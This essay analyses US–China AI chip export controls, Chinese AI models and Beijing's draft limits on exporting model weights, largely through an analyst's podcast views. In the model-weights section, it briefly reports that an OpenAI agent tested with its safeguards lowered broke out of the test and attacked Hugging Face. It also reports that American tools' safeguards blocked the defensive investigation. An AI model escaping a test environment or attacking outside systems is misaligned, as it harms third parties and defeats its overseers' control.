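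Schaefer's main evidence was the change she saw in China in 2018. For years, officials had promoted self-sufficiency as a slogan and pleaded with companies to develop a Chinese operating system and Chinese database software. Companies kept buying American products because that was easier than doing their own research. The action against Huawei and ZTE showed them that Washington could cut off their supplies, and they began to spend far more on research because they now needed self-sufficiency to survive. She thought the official campaign would have succeeded eventually, but slowly.

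In Schaefer's view, it was too late by 2025 to loosen the controls. Chinese buyers knew that Washington could change its mind at any time, so they would keep working on alternatives whether or not they could buy Nvidia's chips. Washington has since allowed sales of the H200 and, within a year, restricted the renting of similar chips, which supports her point.

But dating the turning point to 2018 also weakens her case against the later bans. If Chinese firms had already decided by then to stop relying on American technology, there was less dependence left for the October 2022 rules to end. Some certainly remained, because Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the chip controls, according to McGuire.

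Other analysts share her general view. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a ban speeds up China's own chip development, and CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes China's "whole-of-nation effort" to replace Western chips.

### Trackers, caps and allies

The Action Plan also proposed that the government work with chipmakers on features that verify a chip's location. Schaefer saw the appeal, since officials would no longer have to chase every sale and companies would need fewer lawyers and investigators. But she called it a "hard sell" to ask China to accept American tracking devices in its critical infrastructure after the US had spent five years worrying about secret back doors in Huawei equipment, port cranes and TikTok. On the day she recorded the episode, the CAC had summoned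 Nvidia to answer questions about security risks in the H20. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips stay where they are allowed to be. It was still before Congress in April 2026, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

She also criticized how Washington treated friendly countries. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, she said, a country such as Saudi Arabia might be allowed 50,000 chips a year when it wanted 60,000, and would buy the other 10,000 from China. This was a weak example in 2025, because China had few chips to spare. McGuire calculates that the 35,000 top Nvidia chips the US planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates that year had half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China.

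The Action Plan replaced caps with threats to use tariffs or the foreign direct product rule against countries that did not adopt similar controls. The rule lets Washington control goods made abroad with American technology, even if they contain no American parts, and Biden had hesitated to use it against allies. Schaefer warned that chipmaking allies such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea might stop cooperating if Washington pushed too hard, and that the controls could then break down.

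So far the US has put pressure mostly on other countries. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). None of the five countries is among the chipmaking allies Schaefer was worried about, so her warning remains untested.

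### The case for the controls

McGuire disagrees with Schaefer about the purpose of the controls. He says the Biden administration wanted the largest possible lead over China in AI. That would explain why it offered China no way out of the controls, since nothing China did would have made the administration want a smaller lead. His colleague Sebastian Mallaby suggested that the US could instead have worked with China to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire replied that officials had considered this and did not believe Beijing would cooperate in good faith.

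He argues that computing power is the one part of AI in which the US has a clear advantage, and that China matches or beats it in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. The computing power needed to train a leading model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a fixed shortage hurts more over time. That is why good Chinese models in 2025 did not surprise him. He also notes that Chinese companies keep saying they are short of computing power.

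By McGuire's figures, Nvidia's best chip in late 2025 was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and the two companies' published plans imply a seventeenfold gap by late 2027. Huawei's new chips for 2026 were due to have less processing power than its existing best one. McGuire assumes, very generously, that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, its total computing power would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* calls the chip shortage the most significant threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

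Supporters of the controls can also argue that Beijing already wanted self-sufficiency in chips. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and, a year later, made chips a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan. Some people in Washington told Schaefer that nobody can measure where China would be today without the controls. She dismissed this as an argument from people who were not in China in 2018. Her experience is good evidence that companies' attitudes changed, but it can't show how many more chips China makes as a result.

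### What China can make

Chinese firms have made progress. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, well beyond what the controls were meant to let Chinese factories produce, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* reports that Chinese chipmakers' profits rose 2,850% in the first half of 2026. This fits Schaefer's account of companies that now have a reason to buy and build Chinese chips, though high profits can also be a sign of scarcity.

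Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output for 2025 vary widely. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* cites an internal US government figure of 200,000 and other projections of 700,000 or more. The higher figures include parts that Huawei obtained illicitly from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through two little-known Chinese firms. Nvidia had already shipped more than 3.6 million of its newest chips that year, so China was far behind even by the highest estimate.

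Chinese AI firms were still short of chips in 2026. In July the Beijing firm Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, reportedly using computing capacity from several cloud providers. It then paused new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone, Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026) reported. This partly answers Schaefer's second question from 2023, since the shortage had not stopped a Chinese company from training a strong model but did limit how many people could use it.

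The disagreement over strategy depends largely on what holds back Chinese chip production. Schaefer argues that Chinese companies lacked motivation, which the controls helped to supply. McGuire argues that they lack advanced machinery. If so, motivation will add few chips in the near term, and selling China Nvidia chips just gives it more computing power. Production figures up to 2026 support McGuire's view. That could change if China learns to make the machines itself, and in summer 2026 there were reports that a state-backed company would mass-produce lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

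### Did Beijing want the chips?

In July 2025, Washington allowed H20 sales to China again. Schaefer doubted the common assumption that China had asked for this in exchange for rare earths, the metals whose export it had restricted. MOFCOM had said in a statement, which she found bizarre, that the US had lifted the controls unilaterally. The CAC's summons to Nvidia also suggested that Beijing was not eager for the chip. She thought officials might be happy with Chinese chipmakers' progress and see the H20 as a "poisoned apple", or they might object to Washington making a concession they hadn't asked for and then treating it as part of a bargain. She stressed that she did not know what the negotiators had said to each other.

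McGuire thinks the refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Trump's approval of the H200 five months later fits that theory, but Beijing then held back purchases for months, which fits it less well. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Beijing was ready to allow limited purchases to ease a temporary bottleneck in training, while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The first deliveries came in August, under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each buyer's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. If Beijing had been bargaining for better chips, it would probably have taken more of them, and sooner, unless it was holding out for something even better.

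Schaefer's view had shifted by then. On Trivium China's podcast in July 2026, she criticised Beijing for delaying Nvidia purchases while its AI firms were saying "please, please, please, we need as many chips as we can get". She called the delay a partly ideological bet that made no sense in purely competitive terms.

The two positions are compatible, because Chinese officials may not have wanted H20s in 2025 even though AI firms did. But Schaefer did not distinguish between the government and the firms in 2025 when she questioned the assumption that "China" was desperate for chips, and the assumption turned out to be largely true of the firms. In her later criticism, she also accepts an important part of McGuire's case, that more American chips would have made Chinese AI more competitive. She still disagrees with him about Beijing's motive, and the slow approval of the H200 supports her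 view.

McGuire had warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or later. Nvidia sold US$2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter it reported on 17 November 2026, which would be only 120,000 chips even at a low price of $20,000 each. The sales did not last long, as Nvidia then announced that it had stopped shipping the chips (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026) and left Chinese data centre revenue out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

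## Chinese AI firms, open models and Beijing's limits on technology leaving the country

In 2026 Beijing began to restrict the AI technology that Chinese companies could sell or give away abroad. Some of them now had products that foreigners badly wanted. In April 2023 Schaefer had been wary of hype about Chinese AI models, which outsiders could not yet test.

### Cheap models that users control

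By July 2025 she was much more impressed, mainly because of DeepSeek, which had released an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. On Trivium China's podcast she said this had started "an open-source revolution" in China. If the best Chinese tool was free, nobody would pay for the second best, so DeepSeek's rivals had to release their models too. Ten new open-source AI projects had come out in China within a few days. The US, in her view, had only one major open-weight model, Meta's Llama, and its licence was more restrictive. She called China the global leader in open-source AI, though not in AI as a whole.

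She also thought the Chinese government wanted something different from AI than American labs, which were aiming for artificial general intelligence, a goal with no agreed definition. Chinese policymakers hoped AI would improve factories and help a slowing economy with a shrinking population use its resources better. She traced this attitude to a 2002 speech in which Premier Zhu Rongji valued the internet for what it could do for industry. But she agreed that DeepSeek was pursuing general intelligence, and said the government could still announce a plan for it.

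A year later, on Trivium China's podcast in July 2026, she divided the market in two. American companies sold secure, high-quality, leading-edge models, and China had no great competitor there. Many other customers wanted a cheap model they could control, and for them there was "really only viable Chinese supply". She called this a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity for Chinese firms, even though they had a fraction of their American rivals' resources. She expected their most durable markets to be in poorer countries, where start-ups and public bodies have less to spend.

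Trivium is one of these customers. It uses AI mainly to process large numbers of documents, and Schaefer said she did not care whether the model was Chinese, as long as it was cheap, controllable and good enough. She therefore knows the demand first-hand but also has a stake in keeping such models available.

Schaefer still thought Chinese models were "relatively far behind the leading edge", even after Moonshot released Kimi K3 that month. Others thought the gap was smaller. Fortune (2026) described Kimi K3 as a rival to the best American models, and Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) credits Chinese models with 90% of the capabilities of an American one. In October, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), a Chinese news magazine article, placed DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the world's top ten models. A top-ten model can still be months behind the leader, so Schaefer was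 right that Chinese models were behind. But "relatively far" seems too strong, except perhaps for the hardest tasks, where the last 10% may matter most.

### The Manus order

Manus, the first Chinese AI company to run into Beijing's new limits, did not train its own models. Its product is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks on a virtual computer. Its Chinese parent, Butterfly Effect, was founded in Beijing in 2022 by the entrepreneur Xiao Hong and launched the agent in March 2025. According to Trivium China's *Will Beijing meddle in the Meta-Manus deal?*, the company targeted foreign users from the start, turned down money from Chinese state investors and moved to Singapore in June. Within nine months of the launch, Manus was earning at a rate of US$100 million a year. Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it would buy Manus, reportedly for US$2.5 billion.

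On 27 April 2026 the NDRC issued a one-sentence notice ordering the companies to undo the deal. In a Trivium China podcast recorded that week, *Beijing Unwinds the Meta-Manus Deal*, Schaefer read the notice aloud and drew three clues from it.

One was that the notice cited no specific law, only "laws and regulations". The CAC's announcement of its Didi investigation was also one sentence long, but it named the National Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law. Schaefer inferred that officials thought their legal basis was shaky and did not want to commit themselves to it.

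She also observed that the notice prohibited foreign investment in the Manus "project", not the "company" as one would expect. A project could mean a collection of algorithms, know-how and people, which someone can export illegally. She suspected that officials saw two violations: an unapproved acquisition and an earlier unlicensed transfer of technology from China to Singapore.

The notice named the office responsible, the NDRC's Office of the Working Mechanism for Foreign Investment Security Review. Schaefer's team had hardly heard of it. They found that a 2019 law had called for such a review and that the NDRC had set up the office in 2020, but they found none of its earlier cases that had made headlines. The office resembles CFIUS, the American committee that vets foreign investment. Buyers and sellers in sensitive sectors must declare a deal in advance and wait for a decision. If officials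 reject a deal that has already gone through, the parties must restore the situation before the investment.

But the rules cover only investment within China, and Meta had bought a Singaporean company. Schaefer said the text alone gave the office no power over such a deal, so it must have found some connection to the mainland. She passed on a theory from Cui Fan, a Chinese law scholar who advises MOFCOM, that a Cayman Islands company owned both the Singapore business and, through a Hong Kong company and a foreign-owned company in China, Butterfly Effect. If Meta bought into the Cayman company, control of a mainland company also changed hands, and the parties should have declared it.

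In Trivium China's *Beijing pulls a new lever* (2026), a newsletter she signed on 9 May, Schaefer wrote that Beijing's choice of legal theory would determine how many other start-ups that had moved abroad were at risk. Beijing could argue that the original parent still had a presence in China, or that the technology should never have left.

She also found the office's penalties weak, since the rules contain no fines and officials can at most force a sale. She pointed out that the NDRC wrote the rules before the 2021 crackdown, after which lawmakers raised the fines in several other laws from trivial sums to a share of a company's revenue. Export control law, by contrast, includes criminal penalties, which could seriously threaten Manus employees who are Chinese citizens. One of her colleagues guessed that officials had reached an agreement with both companies before announcing anything.

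Schaefer thought officials were worried that DeepSeek might do the same, and didn't care much about Manus itself. China had spent two decades and a lot of public money trying to produce companies that foreigners would want to buy, and foreigners were now buying them. She expected Beijing to add approval points over the next five to ten years, for instance before a company in a sensitive sector moved its headquarters or licensed its technology abroad. She doubted that one case would deter people from founding companies in China, but said regulators were "great at overdoing it". If they made it too hard to sell a company, founders might start their next one elsewhere.

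She ended the episode by saying that nobody had confirmed any of this and that "this is just us speculating". The caution was sensible, because she was drawing a lot from one sentence and Trivium's own forecast on the case was partly wrong. Its unsigned January note correctly predicted that Beijing would intervene, but said officials would examine the transfer of technology to Singapore and leave the acquisition itself alone. The NDRC then intervened through a review of the acquisition.

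Her broader forecast came true faster than she expected. Rong reports that new State Council rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026, and that Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement with Meta and was independent again. The companies gave way even though the office could not fine them, which could be explained by either the suspected prior agreement or fear of criminal charges.

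### Model weights and MOFCOM's two lists

Blocking a sale doesn't stop a company from giving its technology away. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cited a Financial Times report of 21 July 2026 that MOFCOM was leading talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI firm Zhipu about limiting transfers abroad. The limits could cover model weights. Schaefer discussed the report on the July podcast and said Beijing was trying to balance three concerns.

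The first concern was competitiveness, because a permanent ban on exporting open models would give up the most momentum Chinese technology had ever had abroad. The second was security. A company can withdraw a faulty hosted model but can't recall weights that people have downloaded, and if someone used a Chinese model for a serious attack, on China or on another country, Beijing would face the consequences. The third, control, came from the Manus case. Chinese models were now good enough for officials to ask what foreign companies might extract from them, and the officials had no rules for that.

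A recent incident showed how hard it was to weigh these concerns. An OpenAI agent, running in a test with its safeguards lowered, broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American tools, but their safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker and blocked the work, so it used Zhipu's open model instead. Schaefer found this frightening, but also thought it was a good argument for letting users control their own tools.

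Schaefer expected Beijing to look for a compromise. President Xi Jinping had just given a speech at the World AI Conference encouraging open-source development, then calling for stronger laws, monitoring and emergency response. She took this to mean that China would keep releasing open models but regulate them much more heavily. She guessed that foreigners would be able to use a new model online immediately, but that its weights would be released only after a strict security assessment or some form of licensing.

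If MOFCOM was in charge, it could use two lists. One covers dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, and MOFCOM applies it to rare earths. The other is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which MOFCOM runs with the science ministry and which Beijing used to block an unapproved transfer of TikTok's technology. Schaefer's colleague Cory Combs had explained in a Trivium China (2026) newsletter that the catalogue dates from 2001 and deals with civilian know-how, licensing and technical transfers. MOFCOM's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) bans some exports outright in a short section and restricts others in a much longer one. Schaefer wasn't sure that posting weights online would count as an export.

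She thought either list would be "a terrible pathway", for four reasons:

- MOFCOM is slow. Rare earth licences ran late even when every party wanted the sale to go through, and the AI market can change completely in two months.
- Nobody has an agreed test for whether a model is safe. Data exports had stalled over a similar gap, since no official wanted to be blamed for a mistake.
- Beijing could talk itself into too much security, as she thought it had when it delayed Nvidia purchases. If it kept weights at home, Chinese firms would lose their one real advantage.
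- A major security incident could frighten both governments into stopping all releases without approval.

She was not against regulation as such, and said that reasonable safeguards on open models were "desperately needed".

### The October draft

On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments until 15 November. Schaefer doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the draft, though she may have for Trivium's subscribers.

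| Subject | Schaefer's guess, July 2026 | Draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal tool | the dual-use list or the technology catalogue | the technology catalogue |
| Hosted models | available abroad at once | websites, apps and programming interfaces stay outside the controls |
| Open weights | held back for a strict assessment or licence | technology already public is exempt, with simplified licensing for open-source exports |
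| Choice of models | decisions model by model | thresholds for size, computing power and ranking, plus rules on training data |

She was right about hosted models. ChinaTechNews reports in *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, said they would be exempt even if the underlying model was restricted. But the draft would control putting a restricted model on servers abroad unless the model is already public. This answers Trivium's question, in its January note, of whether running a Chinese model in a foreign data centre would count as an export.

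According to Rong, the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that has at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10²⁶ calculations, or ranks in the world's top ten. It would also restrict models trained on "important data" and ban the export of those trained on "core data", a more sensitive category. AI agents have separate thresholds, such as the ability to plan a chain of 20 or more steps or to coordinate 60 agents at once.

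On these figures, Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 are all large enough to be restricted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the size threshold but would be restricted because of its ranking. Rong expects the rules to have little effect on the open models, because their weights are already public. ERNIE 5.0 is closed and gets no exemption, so in practice the draft is hardest on companies that keep their best models closed.

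Schaefer's guess about weights was only partly right. The exemption covers technology that has "already" entered the public domain, so it may not cover a model that hasn't been released yet. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported simplified licensing for open-source exports, so there may be an approval step, but a lighter one than she described. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. The rule on foreign control would have applied to Manus. The registration form is much less demanding than a strict security assessment. It asks mainly who the parties are, where the technology is going, what it is for and how much it will cost.

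Early signs suggest registration is quick. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it for open releases and overseas licensing, according to Yuyuan Tantian. The weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were also public by then, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported. So far Beijing has avoided the excessive security policy Schaefer feared. However, her first two risks concern licensing and will matter only once MOFCOM has to decide on applications.

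### American plans to shut out Chinese models

Meanwhile, the Trump administration was weighing a ban on Chinese open-source models to prevent a crippling cyber incident and protect the American lead, according to Fortune. Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026) reported that on 22 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and trade blacklisting over covert, large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

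Schaefer saw "a lot of angst" in this but no real strategy. She thought Washington was still treating each popular Chinese product as a fluke that a ban could eliminate. That approach worked when the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's security software in 2024, because no other Russian product took its place. China, however, has an industry that can keep releasing new products. She argued that customers would keep using Chinese models as long as American companies offered no cheap model that users could control.

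Some people in Washington thought a formal ban was unnecessary, because large companies would drop Chinese models if using them merely seemed risky. Schaefer doubted this, given the demand. Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* mentions a report that some 80% of the companies backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz ran on Chinese open models. But those are start-ups, the customers least likely to be put off. A bank with a large legal department might well pay more for an American model, so the tactic could work on big companies even if it failed on small ones. The Sinica guests also found that none of the available legal tools fitted the problem.

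The security argument for a ban doesn't depend on whether cheap alternatives exist, since a government may accept higher costs to prevent an attack. Schaefer's point about weights is a better answer. Once the weights are online, a ban would stop law-abiding American companies from using them, but not attackers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also told Fortune that he did not support a ban, although his company competes with these models.

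Censorship could also become a reason to restrict Chinese models. The 2025 AI Action Plan told officials to test them for Communist Party talking points, and Schaefer expected the results to be used to justify restrictions. She confirmed that DeepSeek avoids subjects such as Tiananmen Square. Early research suggested that much of this came from a filter on the hosted version, which users could probably avoid by running the model themselves. Some bias would remain, because the model learned about China partly from party material. She didn't expect American lawmakers to make such distinctions.

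Her argument is weakest on distillation. Albergotti (2026), in *Washington confronts China's open-source models*, writes that American labs see the Chinese models as essentially stolen goods, and Brookings reports that the labs want Washington to regulate distillation. Schaefer thought Bessent was looking for a reason to go after Chinese models and trying out this one, but the complaint could be justified even if he was. If Chinese firms can sell cheaply partly because they copied expensive American work, the lack of American competitors partly results from the copying, and "just a supply and demand problem" leaves that out. Still, sanctions would punish the developers without removing models that people had already downloaded.

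### The forgotten 5G race

Schaefer ended the July 2026 podcast by saying she suspected that the debate over AI models was focused on the wrong points, as the debate over 5G had been. For years, people in her field had talked about little except the 5G race and had worried that China had more base stations than the US. In the end, 5G made little difference to ordinary consumers and mattered more to businesses. When she asked a college class a few weeks before the podcast who had heard of the 5G race, nobody raised a hand. Many people still see a race in AI, including Kyle Chan (2026), who told the Brookings podcast that the contest between the US and China was arguably bigger than the one between OpenAI and Anthropic.

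Schaefer raised the possibility, without predicting it, that within a year and a half most companies would have a model that was good enough and keep it for years, as Trivium could for its document processing. The most advanced models would then matter mainly for cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Most customers would hardly care if a Chinese regulator took six months to approve a set of weights, so the slow licensing she had called almost certain would do Chinese firms much less harm.
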